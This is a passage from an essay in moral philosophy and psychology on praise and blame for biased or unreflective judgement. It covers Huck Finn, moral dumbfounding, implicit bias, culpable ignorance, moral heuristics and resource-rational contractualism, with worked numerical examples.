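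Arpaly replies that whether an act is accidentally right doesn't depend on how reliably its motive produces right acts. Suppose market forces guaranteed that grocers who pursue profit always charge fair prices. Kant's grocer would then be perfectly reliable, but he still wouldn't deserve credit, because his reason for charging fair prices would have nothing to do with their fairness. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and reads a great novel by accident. Huck's act isn't accidental in this way if he acts because Jim is a person.

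This is a good answer to the worry about reliability, but it depends on what moved Huck. If he only wanted to keep a pleasant companion, he was not responding to the reason that made his act right. His concern for Jim also may not have been very deep. When Jim is captured late in the novel, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate game of a rescue, which prolongs Jim's captivity for the sake of adventure. But Arpaly claims only that Huck deserves credit if he had the motives she describes, so a reader who doubts that he had them can still accept her account.

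The strength of a person's concern also affects how much praise they deserve. According to Arpaly, the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels recorded attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he regarded as weakness of will and easily overcame. She imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, he would deserve very little praise, because his compassion prevailed only when he was exhausted. Huck's concern was strong enough to override a carefully considered decision.

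### Reasons that come after the verdict

Huck knows that he can't justify what he does, whereas most people can give reasons for their moral judgements. But Jonathan Haidt argued in his 2001 social intuitionist model that quick intuitions cause these judgements and that reasoning usually comes afterwards, when someone asks for a justification. If he is right, people who can explain their judgements may deserve no more credit than Huck.

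Haidt's best-known evidence comes from an experiment with University of Virginia students, reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students judged three stories and responded to two requests. In one story, Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that would save his wife's life. Another describes a harmless act of cannibalism. In the third, Julie and Mark, who are brother and sister, have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The requests were to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach and to sign away one's soul to the experimenter.

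The experimenter argued against whatever reasons the students gave. Haidt and his colleagues expected the Heinz story to encourage reasoning and the others to provoke strong reactions that students couldn't explain. Most students condemned the siblings. They mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception, or mentioned emotional harm, although the story ruled it out. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Students made such unsupported statements significantly more often about the siblings than about Heinz. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* quotes their definition: "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

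The evidence for dumbfounding is weaker than its fame suggests. The experiment had only about 30 participants and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, observed that it was still the only direct evidence in the literature. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman report that participants often had reasons that the experimenter's counterarguments didn't refute. The researchers could still manoeuvre them into appearing dumbfounded, but the participants later took back what they had said. Once Royzman and his colleagues accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and the moral standards they accepted, the estimated rate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

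Participants may not believe that the siblings came to no harm, a doubt that *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* also raises. Or they may think that Julie and Mark took a foolish risk, like two people who play Russian roulette and survive. That would be a good reason to condemn them, and the experimenter can't refute it by pointing out that nothing went wrong. Dumbfounding may still occur, but less often. When Cillian McHugh and colleagues conducted similar interviews in 2017, participants admitted to having no reasons in 17 per cent of cases. The rate evidently depends on how researchers define and measure dumbfounding, so the original experiment is poor evidence that most moral judgements lack reasons.

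But having a reason ready doesn't show that it led to the verdict. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses inaccurate explanations of moral judgements and hiring decisions together. In a 2005 experiment, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. One applicant had more formal education and the other was more streetwise. Participants gave education more weight when the man had it than when the woman did. They could sincerely say they had chosen the better-qualified applicant, because they had adjusted their criteria to suit the man.

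Unconsciously adjusting one's criteria threatens moral worth more than dumbfounding does. A dumbfounded person can tell that she has run out of reasons, but someone who adjusts her criteria can still give reasons for her choice. If she happens to choose the right applicant, on Arpaly's account she deserves credit only if the applicant's merits moved her, and her own explanation is weak evidence that they did.

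### Educated intuitions

Even if intuition produces most moral judgements, reasons may have shaped it. The philosopher Peter Railton argues that feelings are part of a learning system. People act, see what follows, and come to feel differently about similar acts. An experienced teacher may sense that a joke is about to humiliate a pupil before she can say why. Her unease comes from having seen pupils hurt many times before, and the likelihood of hurting someone is a moral reason against the joke.

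Hanno Sauer gives conscious reasoning a larger role. In *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017), he accepts that most moral judgements are automatic but argues that earlier reasoning can shape the intuitions behind them. Someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may need to remind herself of the arguments at first, but years later the sight of a steak may put her off immediately. Even if she can't remember the arguments by then, they may still have influenced her reaction. On this view, reasoning after a judgement can be useful because it can shape later judgements.

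Ferrin (2016), in *Intelligent Automaticity in Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, imagines a woman asking her grandparents whether the war in Afghanistan is justified. Her grandfather says no and explains that the war does more harm than good. Her grandmother also says no, but adds only that it is obviously wrong. Many people would think the grandfather has judged better. Virtue ethicists, who base ethics on good character, often allow people to judge without reflecting, but expect them to be able to state their reasons if asked. Ferrin drops this requirement and argues that a person's acquired, implicit values can make her automatic judgements good.

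Experience can also teach people prejudices, which weakens this defence. Rachael's poor impression of Shauntel presumably came from sources such as films, news reports or relatives' remarks. Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein agreed in 2009 that people develop skilled intuition only where their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they find out how their judgements turn out. Rachael may never find out how well Shauntel would have done the job. Huck got better feedback. When he played a cruel trick on Jim, Jim told him how much it had hurt, which prompted Huck to apologise. So the idea of educated intuition may justify giving Huck credit, but not trusting intuition in general.

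Agreement between a first impression and a later judgement doesn't show that the impression was well educated either. Ferrin cites research in which students who saw an instructor for six seconds tended to rate him much as students who had attended his course all semester did. The first group may have quickly recognised good teaching, but the ratings would also agree if both groups were responding to his looks.

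### Awareness and control

Most philosophers think that a person is responsible for an act only if she meets two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the epistemic condition and the control condition. The epistemic condition requires her to know, among other things, what she is doing and which moral reasons bear on it. The control condition requires her to have the right kind of control over what she does. Both conditions are hard to apply to implicit bias, an attitude or association that affects how a person treats members of a group without her intending it.

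Rachael falls short on awareness, because she doesn't know that race has affected her choice. She may not even know that she has the association, though people are more aware of their associations than psychologists once assumed. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked participants to predict their own results on tests of implicit associations with various social groups, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But even if Rachael knew she had the association, she couldn't tell from that alone whether it had determined her choice, since she could also have had good reasons for preferring Katie.

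Rachael can't get rid of the association by deciding to, but she may be able to keep it from affecting her choice. In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment, participants who committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex did not discriminate. Someone who has never heard of implicit bias has little reason to take such precautions, so whether Rachael had enough control depends partly on what she knew.

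The philosopher Jennifer Saul thinks we shouldn't blame people for implicit biases of which they are completely unaware and which they have only because they live in a sexist or racist culture. Once they know about their biases, we can blame them for doing nothing, but not for failing to become unbiased immediately. She also argues against blame on practical grounds, because people are more willing to admit to biases when they don't expect to be blamed.

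In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of the facts that give it moral significance. When someone is conscious of information, it becomes available throughout her mind, so she can check what she is doing against everything she values. A sleepwalker can't do this, which is why we don't hold him responsible for what he does. Rachael can check most aspects of her choice against her values, but not the influence of race. On Levy's view, her discrimination therefore doesn't express her values as a whole, and she isn't responsible for it.

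Jules Holroyd rejects such general excuses in "Responsibility for Implicit Bias" (2012). People are often responsible for things they can influence only indirectly and over time, such as being fit enough to do their jobs. A person may also be at fault for not knowing about a bias she could have discovered. Holroyd's reply is persuasive when applied to a manager whose company has explained the problem to her, but less so when applied to one who has never had reason to suspect it.

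Angela Smith argues that responsibility doesn't require this kind of control, because what we notice, forget and feel usually reflects what we judge to be important. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday didn't choose to forget, but the friend can reasonably ask what it shows about how much she cares. Smith calls people answerable for such attitudes because it makes sense to ask them to defend the attitudes or give them up. If Rachael's association reflects a judgement that African-Americans are less able, she is answerable for it even if she would sincerely deny making that judgement.

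It isn't clear that the association reflects a judgement. Rachael may have absorbed a link between two ideas the way people absorb advertising jingles. Smith can reply that the association, unlike most jingles, influenced a hiring decision. But tiredness can also influence hiring decisions, and it isn't an evaluation. Shauntel could still fairly ask Rachael to explain her decision, because Rachael made it and had the authority to make it. That leaves open how much blame Rachael deserves.

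If Huck deserves credit for helping Jim, a person can earn praise without being aware of the reason she acts on. Someone who thinks Huck deserves that credit, and also thinks Rachael's ignorance of her motives fully excuses her, has to explain why blame should require more awareness than praise. Levy could argue that blame needs a higher standard because it harms people, or he could deny that Huck deserves credit.

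Arpaly treats blame the same way as praise. A wrong act is blameworthy to the extent that it shows too little concern for moral reasons, and more so if the person acts for a sinister reason, such as enjoying someone's pain. Suppose Jeanne tells Joseph to shut up and hurts his feelings. She isn't to blame if she comes from a place where the phrase is harmless, but she is if she knows it will hurt him and says it to let off steam. A person also deserves less blame for a wrong that would take more moral concern to avoid. Arpaly suggests that hiding Jews from the Nazis might have been a duty, but that people who failed to do it were not particularly blameworthy because it required such rare devotion.

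If racial associations are common and hard to detect, as psychologists generally think, avoiding their influence takes more than ordinary concern. Rachael would deserve some blame, but not much. She would deserve more if she cared so little about fairness that she never wondered why all her instincts favoured white applicants. This verdict seems the most plausible because it depends on what her lapse shows about her rather than on whether she was aware of it.

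Outside philosophers' examples, we rarely know that a bias determined someone's decision. Franz (2022), in *Moral Responsibility for Self-Deluding Beings*, notes that the effects researchers have found for implicit bias are much too small to explain conduct by unconscious processes alone. A 2013 meta-analysis by Frederick Oswald and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.15 between scores on the best-known test of implicit racial bias and behaviour. A manager's score on such a test is therefore no basis for blaming her for a particular decision.

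### Self-deception

Franz thinks self-deception is a more widespread problem. He argues that philosophers who write about responsibility usually discuss people who know why they act. But most people rate themselves as better than average at driving and in many moral qualities. They think they are less susceptible than others to fake news and advertising. They attribute their successes to themselves and their failures to circumstances, and they find fault with evidence that threatens their political or religious identity. In Franz's account, a typical person thinks she acts for a certain reason, but other factors also move her. If those factors had been absent, or if she had been aware of them, she probably wouldn't have given that reason.

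Franz's evidence varies in strength. He draws on extensive research into overconfidence and biased assessment of evidence, but he also relies on terror management theory, the idea that people defend their culture partly to suppress their fear of death. A large multi-lab project published in 2022 failed to reproduce one of that theory's central findings.

Franz's main example is Peter, who punches a peaceful climate protester. Peter says that climate change is a hoax, that he has researched it thoroughly, and that he was protecting people's liberties. In fact he is sceptical because the science threatens his political and national identity, and the same motive biased his research. Franz thinks responsibility extends to others, including politicians who failed to provide education about bias, but he doesn't conclude that Peter is blameless. If the protester had ridiculed Peter's beliefs and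 so strengthened them, Franz would give the protester some responsibility for those beliefs, though not for the punch.

The example doesn't show that self-deception reduces blame, because Peter would have been wrong to punch a peaceful protester even if climate change were a hoax. Franz's other example suits the question better. A mother convinces herself that vaccines are dangerous and refuses them for her child, who becomes severely ill. She would have been right to refuse if her belief had been true, so how much blame she deserves depends on how she came to believe it.

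Philosophers disagree about how people usually acquire such beliefs. In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), Levy argues that most people can't assess the scientific evidence themselves, so they sensibly adopt the views of those around them. If their community is misinformed, they will believe falsehoods without having reasoned any worse than other people. Michael Slote argued that the slave owners of ancient Greece couldn't see that slavery was wrong because they knew of no alternative. Michele Moody-Adams instead attributes much of their ignorance to a choice not to find out what they preferred not to know, which philosophers call affected ignorance. The mother may have trusted friends who were wrong, or she may have avoided her doctor because she suspected what he would say.

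### Rosen's regress

Gideon Rosen developed the problem of culpable ignorance into a general argument against confident blame in two papers, published in 2003 and 2004. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person does wrong out of ignorance, she is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. She is to blame for the ignorance only if it results from an earlier failure for which she is to blame, such as failing to check something.
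3. She is to blame for that failure only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or is to blame for not knowing.
4. So she is to blame only if, at some point, she knowingly did wrong.
5. We can seldom be confident that there was such a point.
6. So we can seldom be confident that a person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adapts one of Rosen's cases. A doctor in a hurry to play golf skips the usual check of a patient's chart and gives the patient the wrong type of blood. If she knew she ought to check, she is to blame, and we need not trace the blame further back. But suppose that after twenty years without a mistake, she had sincerely come to believe she no longer needed to check. We would then have to find out whether she was to blame for that belief, which might lead back to another honest mistake.

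Knowingly doing wrong is one way for the regress to end, and it may be more common than Rosen thinks. People often put off a difficult phone call while admitting that they ought to make it now. But it is hard to establish that someone knew she was doing wrong, because when tempted, people tend to change their view of what they ought to do. Many of Batson's coin-tossers may have persuaded themselves that they were being fair. If they suspected otherwise and avoided thinking about it, they came close to knowingly doing wrong. Self-deception can therefore end the regress where honest error would not.

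William FitzPatrick rejects the requirement that the person must at some point have known better. He thinks she can be to blame for her ignorance if it results from faults such as laziness or arrogance and others could reasonably have expected her to avoid it. This seems right about the overconfident doctor. She had the training and the opportunity to realise that everyone makes mistakes, and arrogance is a poor excuse for endangering a patient. A defender of Rosen will say that she couldn't have been expected to correct a fault she didn't recognise, but that standard would excuse people more readily the more arrogant they were.

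Arpaly's account stops the regress in a different way when the ignorance is about morality. Someone who knows he is killing innocent people and thinks it is right has failed to respond to the strongest reason not to do it, so there is no need to look for an earlier mistake. In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues that anyone who thinks honest moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing must also withdraw praise from Huck. She compares moral ignorance with ignorance of ordinary facts. Eve isn't to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly believes is vitamins, and she deserves no credit if she gives him vitamins that she believes are poison. So if believing a wrong act is right removes blame, believing a right act is wrong should remove credit, including from Huck, who believed he was doing wrong.

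Eve's case suggests a reason to keep praising Huck, though someone could instead accept this and withdraw the praise. When Eve thinks the vitamins are poison, she can't be giving them to Sasha because they will do him good. Huck, by contrast, knows what Jim is like and acts because of it. The man who kills innocent people also knows what he is doing to them. Ignorance of ordinary facts removes praise or blame by hiding what makes the act right or wrong, but purely moral ignorance doesn't hide it. This favours keeping the praise for Huck and denying that the killer's sincerity excuses him.

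Many biased people are ignorant of ordinary facts, so this answer covers only some of them. The mother who trusts misinformed friends doesn't know that she is endangering her child. If she had no reason to doubt them, nothing stops the regress and she isn't to blame. Arpaly also accepts that people make honest errors of reasoning, with the gambler's fallacy as a likely example. The asylum judge who commits it without realising may be blameless even though she seriously wrongs an applicant.

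Rachael's moral beliefs are correct, and she had both applications in front of her, but she didn't know that race had affected how she read them. That ignorance reduces her blame if the bias was hard to detect, but it didn't hide Shauntel's merits from her the way a mistaken chart hides a patient's blood type from a doctor.

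## Moral heuristics as the right methods for limited minds

Nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers shorten this principle to "ought implies can", and it suggests a defence of ordinary moral judgement. If people fall short of an ideal standard only because no human being could meet it, they may be reasoning as well as anyone should expect. The defence runs as follows:

1. A person ought to reason in a certain way only if she can.
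2. Nobody can work out all the consequences of her options, or consult everyone they affect, every time she makes a moral decision.
3. So nobody ought to reason in that way every time.
4. So using a simpler method is not in itself a fault.

This conclusion doesn't show that any particular method is good, and it doesn't excuse someone who could easily have reasoned better. To go further, a defender of moral heuristics has to separate what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do.

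After a train crash, for example, the right order in which to treat the injured may be whichever saves the most lives, but patients would die while paramedics tried to calculate it. Instead, paramedics check each person's breathing, circulation and ability to follow a simple command, and sort people by the results. These checks are a way of deciding whom to treat first, but they aren't what makes that order right. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *Utilitarianism* (1861), noting that sailors go to sea with the calculations in their almanac already done. A paramedic who follows the procedure may still send the wrong person to hospital first, but she hasn't reasoned badly.

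### The archangel and the prole

The philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory of moral thinking on this distinction in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he calls the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple principles learned from their upbringing and experience, such as not lying. At the critical level, they work out what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, giving equal weight to equal preferences. They also use critical thinking to select the principles that people should use at the intuitive level.

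Hare describes two imaginary extremes. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, so he can think critically about every case and needs no rules. The prole (a term from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*) can't think critically at all and has to rely on principles he gets from others. Everyone resembles both, to degrees that vary over time. The best principles for such people are those that bring their actions as close as possible to the archangel's.

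This theory can justify a moral intuition even when the intuition gives the wrong answer. Someone who refuses to push a man in front of a runaway trolley may be letting five people die to spare one. But people who found it easy to push others to their deaths would do a great deal of harm in ordinary life, where nobody can be certain that one death will prevent five. Hare would say that the aversion is good to have, and that puzzle cases show only that it can be wrong.

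Bernard Williams objected that people can't think at both levels in the way Hare needs. A woman who regards honesty as only a useful habit may no longer care about it enough to resist a convenient lie, but if she considers it important in itself, she will find it hard to accept a theory that treats it as only a habit worth having. Hare replied that people can think critically when they have time and rely on their principles when they are busy or under pressure. This seems psychologically possible, since a doctor can design a procedure at her desk and follow it without question on the ward.

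A more serious difficulty is that bias can also affect the decision about when to stop following a rule and think critically. If Batson's coin-tossers had felt entitled to ask whether fairness applied to their case, many would probably have found reasons why it didn't. Hare recognised the danger of special pleading and thought it a good reason to keep to one's principles under temptation. His theory also makes the archangel a utilitarian, which many people would reject. A Kantian could keep the two levels but give the archangel a different standard.

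### Simple rules and their surroundings

In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer (2010) rejects Hare's view that ordinary people should approximate an ideal reasoner. He thinks that most moral behaviour is "satisficing", by which he means relying on heuristics instead of calculating the best option. That calculation requires a "small world" in which the person knows all the alternatives, their consequences and the probabilities, as in a trolley problem but not in a marriage.

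Gigerenzer uses a theorem from economics, the theory of the second best, to argue that people shouldn't always get as close to the ideal calculation as they can. If reaching the best result requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others may make the result worse. Simple methods can also be more accurate than complicated ones. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of calculating the best mix of investments, but when he invested for his own retirement, he divided his money equally. With 50 investments, his method would need about 500 years of market data to do better than equal division.

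The formula for bias and noise explains how this can happen. Suppose a simple rule always misses by 3 in the same direction, while a complicated method is right on average but has a standard deviation of 4, because it relies on estimates from limited data. The rule's mean squared error is 3², or 9, and the other method's is 4², or 16, so the biased rule is more accurate.

Gigerenzer's main example of a heuristic in moral life is organ donation. He reports that about 28 per cent of Americans and 12 per cent of Germans have signed a donor card, whereas 99.9 per cent of the French and Austrians are potential donors. Germans and people in many American states have to opt in, but French and Austrian law counts everyone as a donor unless they opt out. Gigerenzer concludes that most people in all these countries follow the same rule: "If there is a default, do nothing about it."

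Differences in knowledge or generosity explain the figures less well. The Netherlands, which had an opt-in law, sent 12 million letters about donation to a population of 16 million, with almost no effect, although only 16 per cent of the Dutch said they were unwilling to donate. In another survey, 69 per cent of Danes and 81 per cent of Swedes were willing, but only about 4 per cent of Danes were potential donors, compared with 86 per cent of Swedes. Both groups may simply be keeping the default, even though only the Swedes seem to live up to their opinions.

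Avoiding paperwork is only part of the explanation. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who published the comparison between countries in 2003, also ran an online experiment in which changing one's status took no effort. Over 80 per cent of participants were donors when that was the default, about twice as many as when it wasn't. Gigerenzer suggests that following defaults helps hold a society together by making people behave alike. He recommends changing the law instead of sending more letters.

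It is less clear that changing the law would save lives. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that actual donation rates are 25 to 30 per cent higher in opt-out countries, after allowing for other influences such as deaths in road accidents. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2020) also finds higher donation rates under opt-out laws. But opt-out countries may have better transplant services for reasons unrelated to the default. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (2024), by Dallacker, Appelius and other researchers from Gigerenzer's institute, therefore follows five countries before and after they switched to an opt-out law. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 per cent a year regardless of the law. The best estimate is that the switch itself lowered the odds by 1.7 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a 6.6 per cent decrease to a 3.5 per cent increase.

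More registered donors need not mean more donations, partly because families can intervene. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates but can create uncertainty*, 15 of 19 opt-out countries that let people record a wish to donate allow relatives to override it. In Germany, the share of people carrying a donor card rose from 22 to 40 per cent between 2012 and 2022, while the donation rate fell. Only five of the 39 countries that Dallacker and colleagues considered had usable data, so changing the default may help elsewhere. But there is much better evidence that defaults affect people's recorded choices than that they lead to more transplants.

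Gigerenzer thinks that a good environment can do more for moral behaviour than a good character, and that moral luck is therefore unavoidable. He may be right about behaviour, but on Arpaly's account this doesn't extend to moral worth. An Austrian who has never thought about organ donation deserves no credit for being a potential donor, because they didn't become one in response to the need for organs.

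### Approximating an agreement

Resource rationality is the view that a method of thought is rational if it makes the best use of limited mental resources. Such a method offers the best balance between the quality of its answers and the time and effort needed to reach them, even if another method would give better answers. Gigerenzer dislikes this idea because it brings back the calculation of a best option, now with the time and effort of thinking included. He recalls Herbert Simon saying that he wanted to sue people who used the term "bounded rationality" for this kind of calculation.

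In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues apply resource rationality to moral thought. They start from the widely shared view that morality helps people with conflicting interests to get along. Contractualists hold that the right arrangement is the one that the people concerned would agree to under suitable conditions. Levine and her colleagues claim that much of human moral psychology makes sense as a set of low-effort ways to predict such an agreement, but they don't defend contractualism as a theory of what is right.

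To work out what rational people would agree to, they use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The parties choose the arrangement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose two people must share ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first gains nothing and would refuse. If they take five each, they gain $5 and $10, which gives the highest possible product, 50. The total is only $15, but most people would probably consider this division fairer.

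Real negotiation takes time, and often the people affected aren't there. Levine and colleagues describe two ways to save effort. A person can imagine what others would agree to, or rely on past agreements, instead of asking. She can also settle on something reusable, such as a rule or a fixed weight for each person's welfare, instead of deciding every case separately. For example, a traveller in an airport queue might have a flight that leaves in twenty minutes. The easiest method is to follow the rule that everyone waits their turn. With a little more thought, he might realise that the others would probably let him go ahead, since any of them could be in his position one day. He could also ask them.

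Which method is best depends on the costs and the stakes. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a paper mainly about the design of AI systems, express the choice as a formula. A person should use the method with the highest expected value of

(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person *N*) − cost of the method

Suppose a rule achieves 80 per cent of the best possible product and takes 1 unit of effort, imagined bargaining achieves 95 per cent and takes 5 units, and real negotiation achieves all of it and takes 20. The table shows each method's net value as the stakes rise.

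| Best possible product of gains | Rule | Imagined bargaining | Real negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **7** | 4.5 | −10 |
| 100 | 79 | **90** | 80 |
| 1,000 | 799 | 945 | **980** |

With these figures, it is best to follow the rule in small matters and negotiate in large ones. Some evidence suggests that people adjust their methods to the stakes. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas and found that more people used an effortful method instead of a general rule when the stakes were higher. But *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), one of 27 commentaries on the theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that mental capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use, because people also prefer some ways of judging to others and habitual judgements persist.

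The theory doesn't cover all moral judgement. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why people condemn victimless acts, such as sex between Haidt's fictional siblings. They also discuss a worker who accepts a very low wage in terrible conditions because she has no better option. Both sides gain from the arrangement, as the theory requires, but many people still think it wrong. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that they understate how much the theory leaves out. Many people think we have duties to cows and to people who will be born in 2150, but neither can bargain with us.

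In another commentary, *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier observe that other moral theories can be combined with resource rationality in the same way. A researcher could assume that morality exists to produce the best overall consequences, and then explain rules as ways to achieve that that take little thought. The same rule might be an excellent shortcut to a fair bargain but a poor one to the greatest welfare. Calling a moral shortcut good, like calling it biased, therefore requires a standard that resource rationality does not supply.

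Even someone who accurately predicts a bargain may lack a reason to follow it. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises this problem for theories of imagined bargaining, quoting the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The traveller who goes to the front because the others would have agreed doesn't have their actual agreement. He can claim at most that he treated them fairly, and to support that claim he needs a moral argument about fairness as well as a correct prediction.

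### Breadth, depth and regret

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models the limits on moral thought mathematically, without assuming contractualism. It represents the morally relevant world as a network, in which each point is someone or something that matters morally and each link is a direct influence of one point on another. A person with limited resources works with a simplified map of this network, which may show a whole group as a single point. The breadth of her thinking is the total number of points and links on her map, and its depth is how many steps into the future she considers.

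If *U*₀ is the value of the situation now, *U*₁ its value one step later, and so on, a person who looks *H* steps ahead estimates the value of an act as

*U*₀ + γ*U*₁ + γ²*U*₂ + … + γᴴ*U*ᴴ

where the superscript on the last *U* marks the final step and is not a power. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later effects count for less. The true value of the act continues the sum for ever. Regret is the true value of the best available act minus the true value of the act that the person chooses.

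Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and an act brings a gain of 3 now and a loss of 1 at every step from step 3 onwards. The alternative, doing nothing, has a value of 0.

| Steps considered | Estimated value of the act |
|---|---|
| 2 | +3.00 |
| 7 | +0.01 |
| 8 | −0.42 |
| All | −4.29 |

Someone who looks seven steps ahead judges the act very slightly better than doing nothing and goes ahead, with a regret of 4.29, while someone who looks eight steps ahead refrains and has no regret. So a small difference in foresight can greatly change the outcome, even between people with exactly the same values.

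Breadth and depth draw on the same resources. In the simplest version of Kanwal and colleagues' model, when forming the map takes few resources, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth a person can reach. The person who could look eight steps ahead can then look only four. At four steps the act seems to be worth +1.61, so widening her moral concern would lead her to do something harmful.

Looking further ahead doesn't always improve the decision either. Suppose the losses stop after step 10 and a gain of 1 at every step begins at step 15. The act's true value is then about +0.91. A person who looks two steps ahead rightly acts, while one who looks eight steps ahead still calculates a value of −0.42 and wrongly refrains. This is a simple case of Gigerenzer's point about the second best, that coming closer to the ideal method can take a person further from the right answer.

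Kanwal and colleagues give the example of a moderator of an online network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads. A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connecting user as well as the extremists. One who looks ten steps ahead sanctions only the extremists, which is better in the long run. Limited breadth can lead to the same mistake, because a moderator who treats the connecting user and the extremists as one group can't sanction the extremists alone, however far ahead she looks.

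The model explains how people with good values can go wrong, but it assumes away other sources of error. Its agents know what matters and how the world works, and they always choose the best option on their map. The model therefore doesn't explain why a participant would toss a coin and ignore the result, since that person had no trouble thinking far enough ahead. A real person also can't measure her own regret, because that requires true values that only an unlimited reasoner could calculate. Kanwal and colleagues write that limited resources do not excuse moral failings, though they think such limits explain many of them.

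They also suggest that moral theories are strategies for different conditions. Utilitarians consider many people, contractualists consider a few people in depth, and virtue ethicists act from trained dispositions without calculating. They call these descriptions caricatures, but a deontologist would object even to a detailed version, because she doesn't think of her duties as an efficient way to produce good outcomes.

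### Testing the defence

Almost any habit of judgement saves some effort or serves some purpose, so a theorist can usually find a reason for it afterwards. The default effect already has several explanations. Gigerenzer says that following defaults holds society together. Decision Science News' *Default effects of organ donation* quotes the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who suggested that people sensibly don't bother to learn about donation because their organs will so rarely be used. In 2006 Craig McKenzie and colleagues reported that people take a default as a hint about what policy-makers recommend. Each explanation makes the behaviour look reasonable for a different reason, and they can't all support the same verdict on it.

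Researchers who study resource rationality also tend to assume their conclusion from the start. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* explains that they try to reconstruct how the mind works by assuming that it makes the best use of limited resources. This assumption can help them find hypotheses, but a model built on it is evidence that people reason well only if it predicts something that a rival model wouldn't. Wu and colleagues' prediction about stakes meets this test, because people who followed rules blindly would have followed them at any stakes. A model doesn't meet it by explaining a known bias with an added demand on mental resources that nobody has measured.

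Rachael's choice of Katie shows how easily the defence can go too far. A shortcut is justified only if nothing better is available for similar effort. Judging the applications by fixed criteria would have taken Rachael little extra effort, so a lack of time would not justify relying on racial associations for a quick answer. The usual calculation also weighs a person's mental effort against the quality of her own decisions, but in moral matters someone else often suffers from her mistake. A fair calculation would weigh the few minutes Rachael saves against the job Shauntel loses, and it would usually favour more thought.

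Framing effects are harder to defend than default effects. A default may carry information about what others recommend, whereas the two wordings of the disease problem are equivalent. Anyone can see this with a little thought, so "ought implies can" doesn't excuse being swayed by the wording. A defender could reply, following Cherniak, that nobody has time to check every description for an equivalent one. This reply is weaker when hundreds of lives are at stake, because by the standard of resource rationality, people should then think harder. However, extra reflection didn't help Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants. They may have had little reason to try harder because the lives were imaginary, but the result still doesn't support the defence.

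Even if this defence succeeds completely, it doesn't show that people's intuitions are reliable in such cases. People who respond to wording because they use an excellent general method aren't irrational, but at least one of their two verdicts is still false.

A rule that works in one environment may also fail in another. Sunstein's misfiring rules are examples, and Gigerenzer, who accepts the point, gives a simple one. Parents who divide their time equally among their children every day will give two children the same total over their childhoods, but not three. Suppose three children are born three years apart and each leaves home at 18. The eldest has three years alone with the parents, three years with half their attention and twelve with a third of it, a total of 8.5 years of full attention. The youngest gets the same total in the reverse order. The middle child never has her parents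 to herself and gets only 7 years.

Other heuristics on Gigerenzer's list depend even more on their surroundings. Copying one's peers can lead people to give to charity or to discriminate against minorities, depending on the group. Someone's good behavior when she copies generous colleagues is poor evidence that she responds to moral reasons, because the same rule would lead her to behave badly among prejudiced colleagues. Her response when she learns that a rule has failed is better evidence. Parents who start spending extra time with their middle child after noticing that she has missed out show that they were using equal shares as a way of being fair.

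## What people who know they are biased ought to do

A parent who learns that dividing her time equally has given her middle child too little can start spending more time with that child. Someone who learns that she judges some people too harshly has a harder problem, because her next judgement of them will probably be too harsh as well. She must decide what to do while expecting to act wrongly later. Philosophers have debated such decisions since the 1970s, usually using the example of an academic who procrastinates.

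### Professor Procrastinate

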